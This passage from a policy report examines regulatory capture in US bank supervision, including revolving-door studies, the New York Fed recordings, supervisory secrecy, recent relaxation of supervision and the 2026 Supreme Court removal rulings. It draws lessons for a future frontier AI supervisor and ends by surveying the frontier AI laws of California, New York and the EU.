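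*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared the two explanations using about 34,000 CVs from a professional networking site, all belonging to people who had worked for a US federal or state banking regulator. The analysis ran from 1988 to 2013. It measured strictness by the number of severe public orders each agency issued in each state and year.

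More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was heavier, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were trading leniency for jobs. More people also joined the regulators at those times, and enforcement was about six times as strongly linked to arrivals as to departures. Both findings fit the schooling explanation, in which people work for regulators to gain knowledge that private employers value.

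Lucca and colleagues call their test somewhat naive, and it could easily miss capture. It covers all the agencies' employees, many of whom never examined a bank. It also counts only formal orders, while most supervision happens in private. An examiner hoping for a job at a bank could drop a criticism of it without affecting the state's total number of formal orders.

The same CVs provide clearer evidence that regulators have trouble keeping staff. About 88% of those who joined a regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later. The median stay across the sample was six years, and people with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others.

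Later research looked at what happens when financial firms hire former regulators. Such hiring is common. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites a finding that 31% of 994 listed financial firms had at least one former regulator on the board or among senior executives. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied these hires between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after a hire, the firm-specific part of share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average. Firms also borrowed less. Neither change followed when a firm hired someone from an agency that did not regulate it.

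Shive and Forster's results suggest that firms often hire former regulators to help them manage risk. They found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before or after a hire. But they could see only public enforcement actions, so they conclude only that any trading of favours is not flagrant.

The best evidence for capture through careers comes from a federal ethics rule that bars civil servants whose basic pay reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) from contacting their former agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after leaving. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (*Closing the Revolving Door*, 2023) examined federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021 and found unusual clusters of employees just below the threshold at 33 agencies, including the FDIC. They estimate that 49% of staff at these agencies responded to the incentive to stay below it, giving up about $6,400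 in pay on average.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, provided a check because its staff were exempt until 2013, and the cluster appeared there only after the exemption ended. SEC lawyers above the threshold, whose outside job prospects had worsened, then brought more enforcement actions. This is close to an ideal test because the value of an industry job changed for reasons unrelated to the firms under investigation.

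The two sets of findings are compatible. Banks may mostly want former regulators for their expertise, while the hope of a job still softens some officials' decisions. The payroll study is better at detecting the second effect because it covers people while they are still in government. But it measures public enforcement by lawyers, and the hope of a job might affect an examiner's private judgement of a bank more or less strongly.

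People also move from industry into government. *The reverse revolving door in the supervision of European banks* (Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues, 2023) found that about a third of the executive directors of Europe's national banking supervisors had worked in finance. Before the euro area created a single supervisor, banks in countries with such directors tended to hold less capital and grow faster. This could mean that former bankers are lenient, or that governments already inclined to leniency appoint them. *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research which found that SEC staff hired from industry favoured their former employers, though this faded over time.

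### Two examiners at the same bank

Comparing different regulators at the same bank helps to separate capture from differences between banks. Federal and state examiners alternate at some state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, usually of 12 or 18 months, regardless of the bank's condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) uses these rotations to compare ratings from 1996 to 2010.

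Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those that left a bank with a poor rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal judgements. Banks held more capital and recorded more bad loans while the federal examiner was in charge.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked why the states were softer. Examiners in more lenient states moved into finance less often, the opposite of what we would expect if the prospect of finance jobs explained the leniency. Measures of a state's general level of corruption did not predict leniency either. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard.

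This is good evidence against the simple view that examiners do banks favours in return for jobs, but job moves are an ambiguous measure. The researchers also treat them as a sign of ability, since banks hire capable examiners. A state with able examiners could therefore look strict even if the prospect of bank jobs made some of them more lenient.

The local economy had the most influence on the gap between federal and state ratings, which grew by about half when unemployment was one standard deviation higher. State officials apparently went easier on banks to protect local jobs and lending when both were in danger. Whether this counts as political capture is debatable, because protecting jobs is also in the public interest. But the leniency had drawbacks. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and a bank whose federal and state ratings had differed more in the past was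 more likely to get into serious trouble later.

An AI supervisor could face a similar temptation even if none of its officials wanted a job at a developer. A government that counts on a few companies for growth or military advantage may be reluctant to delay their products, especially in a recession.

### Inside the New York Fed

An internal review and a set of secret recordings give some idea of what examiners say to each other, which statistics do not show. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what its supervisors should learn from the financial crisis. Beim (2014) later described the project to the Senate.

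Beim's report described a culture in which managers sought consensus and layers of review weakened examiners' findings, according to *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a ProPublica investigation that Common Dreams republished. Examiners feared contradicting their superiors, and some people thought supervisors showed "excessive deference" to banks. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* recounts that many examiners relied on good relationships with bankers and believed that avoiding confrontation would help.

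One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark, but he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). The review is valuable because it records insiders' criticism of their own institution, but it relies on interviews conducted after the 2008 financial crisis and has no comparison group. Some interviewees also blamed the deference on a lack of seniority and training, as CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports. An inexperienced examiner may give way to a confident banker without sharing the banker's outlook.

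Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as one of the specialists it hired to make supervision tougher. The Fed assigned her to Goldman Sachs, where she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

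ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in 2014. In one meeting, a senior official called a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander legal but shady, and colleagues discussed how hard to press Goldman about it. The New York Fed denied protecting Goldman and said it had dismissed Segarra for poor performance. A U.S. Senate hearing in November 2014 covered reports by former employees about other examination teams, including the one at JPMorgan.

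The recordings are more direct evidence of deference than an interview, but Segarra chose when to record and journalists chose what to broadcast. The recordings also do not show whether the finding about Goldman was correct. A federal court rejected Segarra's claim of unlawful dismissal partly because the policy requirement appeared in Federal Reserve guidance, while whistleblower law protected only reports of violations of a law or regulation. An examiner who could cite a binding rule would have had a stronger legal position against her managers.

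GAO later looked for weaknesses that would make capture easier at the OCC. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that the OCC had no policy of checking its data on conflicts of interest when it chose examination teams, and made nine recommendations. *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019) reported that the OCC also did not require examiners or managers to record important discussions with bankers, even though these could affect whether it acted. Teams had to delete drafts of key documents, so an outsider could not see whether a criticism had disappeared after a conversation with the bank. GAO did not need to find a captured examiner to identify these weaknesses.

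### Does discretion make capture worse?

Discretion gives an official more to offer a firm, and secrecy makes a favour harder to detect. Some evidence fits this concern. In the study of alternating examiners, the gap between federal and state ratings was widest for bank management, the component that depends most on judgement. The payroll study found the strongest career incentives at agencies with broad powers and little oversight by elected officials. These agencies can issue rules without White House review and bring their own lawsuits.

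Neither finding isolates the effect of discretion. Management is difficult to judge, so poorly trained examiners might disagree about it most even without outside influence. Agencies with broad powers tend to oversee industries that pay well, which gives agency staff more reason to protect their job prospects there. The payroll study associates freedom from elected officials with stronger career incentives, but that freedom also protects regulators from political pressure.

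Fixed rules do not eliminate regulatory capture. State and federal examiners gave different ratings while applying the same rules, and Silicon Valley Bank's examiners excused an apparent breach of a binding liquidity requirement. An industry that influences rule-writers can also prevent strict rules from being written. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that agencies where staff guarded their job prospects issued about nine fewer rules, and the rules they did issue required less paperwork from firms.

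Discretion probably makes capture easier and harder to detect, but the evidence does not establish that supervised industries are more captured overall than those governed by fixed rules. A fair comparison would have to include companies' influence on rules while officials draft them.

### Lobbying over AI laws

Companies have tried to influence each of the main laws on frontier AI. In Europe, *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had urged officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently "high risk" under the planned AI Act. The text the European Parliament adopted that June did not treat them that way. Later that year, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for the most general models with codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral had lobbied for lighter treatment with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become its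 adviser and shareholder. The final Act still included binding duties.

California's Senate Bill 1047 would originally have created a state office for frontier models and let the attorney general sue a developer over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe occurred. Legislators removed both provisions in August 2024, and *TechCrunch* reported that they had taken advice from Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A narrower law, Senate Bill 53, passed a year later with Anthropic's support.

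New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After technology companies and investors campaigned against the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed in December to sign it on condition that legislators cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. By then, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

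A change that a company requested is not necessarily evidence of capture. Developers know things that legislators need to hear, and some objections to the California bill came from academics and start-ups. The companies also disagreed with one another, which limits what any of them can achieve. But the lobbying affected how much supervision could exist, since the office removed from the California bill might have become a supervisor.

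The main advantage of fixed rules here is that outsiders can compare drafts. Anyone can see that the New York fines fell by 90% and ask the governor why. If an examiner softens a demand after meeting with a developer, there may be no public document to compare. But a concession in a statute benefits every developer and can last for years, while a lenient examiner affects one company until someone notices.

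### Developers and the officials who test their models

Research on regulatory capture in AI is at an early stage. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how industry exerts influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy and nine control of information. Seven mentioned the high status of AI companies, which could lead officials to adopt the companies' outlook. The experts mainly worried that regulation would be absent or weak.

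The interviews record opinions from a small sample and took place before California and New York passed their laws. They are useful as a list of channels of influence to watch, but they cannot show how much influence companies had or whether an AI supervisor would resist it.

The career incentive is large. Most US civil servants on the general pay scale could earn no more than $195,200 in 2025. That December, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, more than seven times as much. An AI examiner who hoped to join a developer would have far more at stake than the $6,400 that federal staff gave up to protect their prospects.

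People already move in both directions between AI developers and the government bodies that test their models. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before leading research at what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Jade Leung left OpenAI to become the institute's chief technology officer. In the United States, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic.

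None of these moves is evidence of favouritism. Governments could hardly have tested frontier models without people who had worked on them, and the institutes had no power to fine a company or block a release. A supervisor with those powers would have more to offer a future employer. There are also few developers, so an official who antagonises two or three of them could lose the chance of getting most of the best-paid jobs in the field. Private auditors have an even more direct incentive to favour a developer if it pays them.

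### Remedies and what they cost

Wills proposes many protections for an AI supervisor, most of them borrowed from banking. They include moving examiners between firms at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised. Agencies have adopted several of these measures, but there is much more evidence that the policies exist than that they reduce leniency.

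The OCC rotates the heads of its large-bank teams under the same five-year limit as the Federal Reserve. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that in 2024 GAO criticised the FDIC for not requiring the same of the managers who oversee its large-bank cases. GAO assessed whether the safeguard existed but not whether examiners became stricter after a move. If deference can set in within three weeks, as the New York Fed supervisor believed, a five-year limit comes far too late to prevent it.

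Rotating examiners also means losing their knowledge of the firm. The visiting staff in the Dallas district managed without such knowledge because they already knew how to judge property loans. AI examiners would have fewer established methods to rely on, so a newcomer might take longer to become useful. Replacing part of a team each year would bring in new people while keeping some who understand the developer's systems.

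Moving examiners out of a firm's offices is another way to limit daily contact. The OCC planned to do this at large banks, but its new head, Joseph Otting, cancelled the plan as impractical in 2017, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. That decision removed a chance to compare examiners' findings before and after a move.

Cooling-off periods, which restrict what officials can do after they leave their jobs, have the best evidence. The SEC's lawyers enforced more when the one-year restriction began to apply to them. But Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that extending it to two years would reduce leniency across government by only 0.5% and the supply of staff by 0.13%, and that removing it would increase leniency by 1.7%. The effects are small partly because staff can avoid the restriction by keeping their pay below the threshold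 at which it applies. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found that such restrictions had limited effects on public utility commissioners.

A stricter ban would deter some of the people a supervisor most needs. US bank regulators historically attracted capable examiners despite low pay because the work could lead to a job in banking, according to a paper summarised by Legal History Blog (2023). AI researchers would give up much more income than ordinary civil servants during a long ban, so the estimate for civil servants probably understates the deterrent effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) recommends varying the limits by agency and by the new job. An AI supervisor might bar examiners from joining a developer they had just examined but allow them to move to a university or an unrelated company. Basing the ban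 on duties rather than salary would also close the loophole in the federal law. A temporary ban on examining a former employer makes sense for people coming from industry if favouritism fades with time.

Horizontal examinations make it easier to notice when a team is unusually lenient with the firm it supervises. An agency need not lose much expertise by using them, since specialists in a subject such as cybersecurity can examine every developer. However, they would not reveal that an agency had become lenient towards the whole industry.

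Overlapping agencies can help if the stricter one is always present. Federal and state examiners typically oversaw a bank at the same time until they began alternating examinations. Agarwal and colleagues found that this switch led to more lenient ratings, compared with similar banks that had not switched. The change was meant to reduce banks' costs, and it did. Overlap can make matters worse if firms can choose their supervisor, and the same study found that more new banks entered states with more lenient examiners. Two AI agencies would also have to compete for the same few specialists, so a small second team that rechecked selected findings might be more realistic than two full supervisors.

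Internal review has a similar weakness. At the OCC, staff other than the examiners review examination findings before the bank receives them, which makes it harder for one captured examiner to protect a firm. At the New York Fed, however, layers of review weakened criticism. If a reviewer can delete a finding without explanation, the firm can try to persuade the reviewer as well as the examiner.

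Better records would address this with little loss of expertise. If examiners had to log important conversations with a developer and keep their drafts, an inspector could trace a finding that disappeared and ask who removed it. Officials might respond by keeping sensitive discussions out of the log, as bankers and developers can, but missing entries before a major change of position would still give investigators somewhere to start.

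## Evidence on secrecy and political control of supervisors

A log of conversations with a developer would help an inspector inside the agency, but the public would not normally see the log or the findings. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge supervisors. It also lets a new government relax supervision without changing the rules that firms must follow, as has largely happened in US banking since 2025.

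### Why examination findings are secret

The Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request US government records, exempts bank examination reports. A bank needs its supervisor's permission to publish its own rating.

One reason to keep bank examinations confidential is that managers are more likely to admit that a control has failed if the admission stays private, and examiners can write more bluntly. Another is that examination files contain trade secrets and private information about customers. The third reason is specific to banking. A bank lends out most of its deposits for long periods and cannot repay everyone at once, so news of a bad rating could start a run that destroys the bank even if the examiner was wrong.

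The fear of runs mostly does not apply to AI developers. A critical finding might drive away a developer's customers or investors, but losing them would not make its models more dangerous, and the prospect of losing them might encourage it to take more care. Trade secrets matter at least as much as in banking, because anyone who stole a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) could run the model. Candour matters too, because an examiner of AI developers would depend heavily on conversation.

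AI oversight also has its own reason for secrecy. Attackers can learn what to try from a report that a certain trick defeats a model's safeguards. But this reason usually no longer applies once the developer has fixed the weakness, so it justifies delaying publication or removing some details, but not keeping the whole finding secret permanently.

### Who notices a supervisor's mistakes

Tarullo describes an asymmetry in who can see supervisors' mistakes. A bank knows exactly what an examiner has demanded of it. If the demand seems excessive, the bank can go to the examiner's superiors, a court or a friendly member of Congress, so supervisors hear about their excesses promptly. If the examiner instead overlooks a flaw in the bank's risk model, the public has no way to know, and supervisors hear about such omissions mainly after a failure.

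Other regulators get more balanced feedback. People who live near a factory may notice dirtier air when environmental inspectors are lax, and workers can see at least some of the hazards that safety inspectors miss. A bank's flawed risk model may do no visible harm for years, until property prices fall and losses exceed its predictions. Senior officials in the agency have a milder version of the same problem, because banks complain to them about strict examiners but nobody reports the weaknesses that examiners miss.

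Even when outsiders can see a problem, they may have no reason to report it. Analysts knew about Silicon Valley Bank's unrealised losses, but Tarullo points out that they had no particular motive to take their concerns to the regulators.

Politics adds to the imbalance, since few voters want less lending while the economy is growing. In January 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. Banks objected, and at a hearing that September members of Congress from both parties complained that the guidance would harm growth. Over 500 banks failed in the following years, many after heavy losses on commercial property. The guidance might not have prevented these failures, but political pressure just before the crisis clearly favoured leniency.

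In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's supervision chiefs made it easier for banks to report strict examiners. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) encourages banks to tell senior officials when examiners depart from the new principles, most of which limit what examiners may criticise or demand. Inviting the public to report lenient examiners would achieve little, because outsiders do not know what examiners have let pass.

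An AI supervisor would face the same asymmetry. A developer will object at once if its product is delayed, but the people endangered by a lenient decision may never learn of it, especially if officials approve models using unpublished criteria.

### What changed when enforcement orders became public

Until 1989, US bank regulators generally kept their formal enforcement orders private. A law passed after the thrift failures of the 1980s then required them to publish the orders. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, compared regulators' behaviour before and after the change. They had to devise a sampling method to find the earlier, unpublished orders.

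Once the orders were public, regulators issued more of them and intervened sooner. They also relied more on warning signs that the public could see. The orders became longer and more complex, with more boilerplate.

The before-and-after comparison may reflect other changes, because the same law altered much else about bank regulation during a wave of failures. Kleymenova and Tomy therefore compared counties by local newspaper circulation. Regulators stepped in sooner and more often where circulation was higher, as one would expect if publicity was affecting them. New legal powers alone would not obviously have produced that pattern, although counties with many newspaper readers may differ in other ways.

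Publicity also affected the banks. The study's 2020 draft, as summarised in Chicago Booth's business research round-up *Teamwork Counts More for Men Than Women*, reported that banks under orders were 36–45% more likely to fail after the law changed. They also failed nearly nine months sooner, as depositors withdrew their money. A related paper by Kleymenova and Tomy, *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, found that these deposits mostly went to neighbouring banks and came back in the years after the order ended.

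These results partly justify the fear of runs, since depositors did react to bad news, but they do not show that publication was a mistake. Some of the banks might have failed anyway, and closing a failing bank sooner can reduce the insurance fund's losses, as Correia and colleagues found for stricter examiners during the 2008 crisis.

The greater reliance on public warning signs is more troubling for AI. If publicity makes examiners prefer cases they can easily defend in public, an AI supervisor might focus on a released model's well-known faults and neglect a less visible problem in a model deployed internally.

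### Private notices and the Silicon Valley Bank files

Publication might also have pushed supervision into informal channels. Tarullo expects that supervisors who had to publish more would rely more on informal communication with banks. Kleymenova and Tomy's study counts only formal orders, so it cannot show whether this happened. The New York Fed issued 75 private notices for each formal action between 2011 and 2014, which would fit such a shift, but there is no comparable figure from before 1989. The evidence supports the claim that disclosure brought earlier and more frequent formal action, but nobody has measured how much other supervision became informal.

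Research on the private notices themselves depends on access to confidential files. In *Parsing the Content of Bank Supervision* (2016), Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hirtle and Lucca used the Federal Reserve's database of MRAs and found that examiners raised more issues at larger banks and fewer at banks with higher profits and better loans. This suggests that examiners were responding to real differences in risk, but outsiders cannot use it to judge whether a particular notice was justified.

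One commenter on the OCC and FDIC's new rule on matters requiring attention (MRAs) claimed that a high percentage of examiners' findings concern non-financial risks. Outsiders cannot check this claim across the industry.

Outsiders can examine the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank because the Federal Reserve took the unusual step of releasing many of its supervisory documents after the bank failed. Anyone can now sort the bank's notices by subject. Tarullo used the documents to conclude independently that examiners had concentrated on the bank's process for managing liquidity and given too little attention to its actual liquidity. The FDIC did not publish equivalent files on Signature, so outsiders have less to compare.

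Most of the released documents are letters and reports that the Federal Reserve sent to the bank, so, like the investigators' reports, they leave out internal discussions. An agency that wanted outsiders to learn from its failures would also have to preserve and release the recommendations that officials rejected, with their reasons.

Another limit of releasing old files is that they record only what examiners noticed. Tarullo's main doubt about disclosure as a remedy is that supervision often fails because supervisors miss problems. Outside experts might spot what examiners missed if they read the files early enough, but they got the files on Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had closed.

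### The banks' complaint

Banks reasonably complain that examiners' expectations, set in private, can work like rules. A bank does not break the law merely by disagreeing with an MRA, but leaving one unresolved can lead to a worse rating, which can block a merger. The American Action Forum, a think tank, says that such notices often operate as "de facto mandates". If examiners ask several banks for the same change, the industry in effect gets a new requirement without a published draft or a chance to comment.

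According to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine, banks have also complained for years that supervisors' findings are inconsistent and that their expectations are not always tied to a clear breach of law or a material financial risk. Tarullo, who defends supervision, accepts that some of these complaints are justified.

A bank knows what the examiner has asked for and can contest it, even if appealing is unattractive, so secrecy does not leave it helpless. The complaint about secrecy is stronger as an argument about legitimacy, because competitors, customers and legislators also have an interest in the requirement but never see it.

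Agencies can meet much of this complaint without publishing anything about a particular bank. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency for Supervisory and Enforcement* (2026) reports that the OCC has released its internal manual on MRAs for the first time. Guynn and Williams also told examiners to describe each deficiency specifically enough for a typical bank employee to know what would count as fixing it. They said that banks in a horizontal examination should receive the results in confidence, including comparisons with the other firms. An AI supervisor could adopt all three practices, although with only a few developers, even an anonymous comparison might reveal their identities.

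### How far supervision moved in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes in US bank supervision are a useful test of how much depends on discretion, because the agencies changed how examiners work while most capital and liquidity rules stayed in place.

| Change | Date | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The OCC and FDIC narrowed the definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice and the grounds for an MRA. | Proposed October 2025, in force since 2 November 2026 | Public draft, 36 comments and a final rule |
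| The Federal Reserve raised its own thresholds for MRAs and enforcement. | October 2025, then April 2026 | Internal memos that it later published |
| The Federal Reserve made it easier for a large bank to count as "well managed". | In force since January 2026 | Public draft, comments and a final notice |
| The Federal Reserve planned to cut supervisory staff by 30%. | Reported October 2025 | Management decision |
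| The Federal Reserve restricted horizontal examinations of large banks. | April 2026 | Internal memo |

The new definition changes how likely the harm must be. Some courts had relied on a description that a federal regulator, John Horne, gave Congress in 1966. He described a practice as unsafe if it was imprudent and its "possible consequences" included abnormal risk, loss or damage. The OCC (2026) and the FDIC now generally require that the practice be likely to do material harm. The other ground, a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, may still cover a practice with a small chance of destroying a bank. An AI law that copied only the requirement of likely harm would miss many of the severe but unlikely dangers that governments worry about most.

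The Federal Reserve's tests are more demanding in some respects. To base an MRA on a threat to a bank's soundness, examiners must find a significant probability of significant harm to the bank's finances, unless the deficiency has already caused such harm. To take enforcement action against an unsafe practice, they must find an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher than normal or significant. They also need enough evidence to show that their estimates of probability and severity are plausible. AI examiners would struggle to meet such a test for catastrophic misuse because they have no record of past losses.

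Tarullo notes that, under the ratings change, a large bank can now count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are "deficient", provided that its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. The new approach therefore relies on measures that examiners are supposed to look beyond, such as the capital ratio, which stayed high at Silicon Valley Bank.

Under the April memo, examiners may now conduct a horizontal examination of large banks only if a senior official decides that its benefits outweigh its costs. Tarullo accepts some limit, because examiners may have used these reviews to impose uniform procedures, but he considers requiring approval for each one a much wider constraint. The requirement also weakens a safeguard against capture.

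The same memo changed how examiners close a notice. They should generally rely on the bank's own internal auditors to confirm that a problem is fixed, and should not wait to see whether the fix lasts. If the fix later fails, they can issue a new notice. Banks will no longer have notices that stay open for years, but a fall in the number of open notices will become a poor measure of whether banks are getting safer.

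Those who made the changes argue that examiners spent too much time on paperwork. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said a focus on material financial risks would strengthen the banking system, according to Fortune (2025). The OCC and FDIC cite the 2023 failures as a reason for the new focus, and Silicon Valley Bank's case gives them some support. The bank's bond losses could have justified a notice under the Federal Reserve's new test, which allows examiners to value a bank's assets at market prices. Many of the technology notices might have become suggestions, giving examiners more time to examine the bonds.

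Opponents told the OCC and FDIC that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, and that the 2008 crisis showed how slowly regulations follow changes in banks' products. The agencies replied that the first claim did not match their supervisory experience. That experience is confidential, so the public has little way to judge the reply.

Nobody yet knows whether the changes have made banks less safe. Tarullo thinks their effects may stay hidden until a shock causes unexpectedly large losses. He calls relaxing supervision without changing the rules "stealth deregulation". The agencies announced much of the relaxation, but outsiders still cannot tell whether playing down "process" means examiners have stopped checking the models some banks use to calculate their capital.

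The Federal Reserve issued three versions of its supervisory principles in less than 11 months. It issued the first on 29 October 2025 and replaced it in April 2026. The third, its *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), is dated 24 September. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve could make such changes without the process that applies to substantive regulations. The banks' objection to rule-making through private supervision therefore applies equally to changes that favour banks.

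The agencies are also revising capital rules, but they are doing so in public. In March 2026 they proposed a revision that Tarullo considers much friendlier to banks than an abandoned 2023 plan, though it would limit the option that let Silicon Valley Bank leave unrealised bond losses out of its capital. Anyone can read the proposal and weigh the concession against the tightening, which outsiders cannot do for the private decisions of several thousand examiners.

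Limits on examiners also last longer when they are written into a regulation. A future head of supervision at the Federal Reserve could reverse the April memo with another memo, while the OCC and FDIC would normally need a new rulemaking to reverse their limits. Fixed rules can thus preserve lenient supervision as well as strict requirements.

### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

Congress long tried to protect some regulators from political pressure by letting the President dismiss their leaders only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court largely ended that arrangement but made an exception for the Federal Reserve.

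In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not restrict President Trump's removal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which independent agencies had relied. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power and so must answer to the President. Tarullo notes that the holding formally covers only the FTC, but the Court relied on the FTC's powers to make rules, decide cases and enforce the law, which the bank regulators also have.

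In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court reached a different result for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom the President had tried to dismiss over allegations of mortgage fraud. The Court held 5–4 that the governors' protection from removal is constitutional and that the President must give governors notice and a hearing before removing them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Cook remains in office while the case continues. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the Court looked to a history of central banking that began before the Constitution and inferred from it a tradition of keeping monetary policy free of political interference.

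A new federal AI supervisor would probably fall under *Slaughter*. If it could write rules, demand changes and impose penalties, it would have the powers that made the FTC an easy case. The Court left open a possible exception for offices that do not exercise executive power. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Court's examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, but AI supervision has no comparable history of independence. A body that only tested models and published the results might have a better argument for an exception, though it would lack most of a supervisor's powers.

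Congress probably could not solve the problem by giving the job to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote to *Cook*, the Court accepted the Federal Reserve's existing enforcement powers but declined to endorse new ones that are "attenuated from monetary policy". It would be hard to argue that inspecting AI models is closely connected with monetary policy.

The President's control might extend below the head of the agency. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the breadth of *Slaughter* could give the President direct control over almost all federal employees. Later cases would have to settle whether it does. If they decide it does, an examiner who resisted pressure to approve a politically favoured model could have little protection.

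A serious argument for political control is that officials who can delay valuable products are deciding how much risk the public should bear, and voters can hold a President responsible for those decisions more easily than they can a commissioner with a fixed term. But Presidents gain from growth before the next election, while the harm from lax supervision may come after they leave office. A developer could also appeal to the White House whenever its examiners proved difficult.

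Legal independence would not have prevented the recent retreat from bank supervision. Tarullo finds that the President's appointees at the banking agencies had accepted the administration's control before *Slaughter*. The Federal Reserve kept its legal protection, but it cut back supervision as the other agencies did, under a vice chair the President had chosen. Protection from dismissal helps an official who wants to resist pressure, but it does little if the President appoints someone who already agrees with the administration.

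The rulings also affect fixed rules, because an agency head whom the President can dismiss may decline to enforce them. But rewriting or repealing a regulation normally requires a public proposal and reasons that a court can review, and statutory duties stay in force until Congress changes them. The rulings concern federal offices, so they do not prevent a state from giving its own AI regulator more independence.

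## Frontier AI under written law: what the rules require and what they have caught

States have written most of the American law on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a statute on catastrophic risk, and the European Union imposes its own duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. All four laws are fixed rules in form, but the American ones mostly require a developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan. Their definitions of a reportable incident leave out some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026.

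### The main duties

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen explains that it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

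A large developer must publish a safety framework. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, the framework must explain how the company uses national and international standards and industry best practices, identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and manages the risks of internal deployment. The developer must also publish a shorter transparency report with each new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

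This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from one of a few listed causes, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

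New York's RAISE Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. The developer of a model classed as a systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, describes these duties in more detail.

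| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties limited to developers with revenue over $500 million | Same | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Safety framework | Published and reviewed every year | Same | Required by the code of practice and sent to the Commission |
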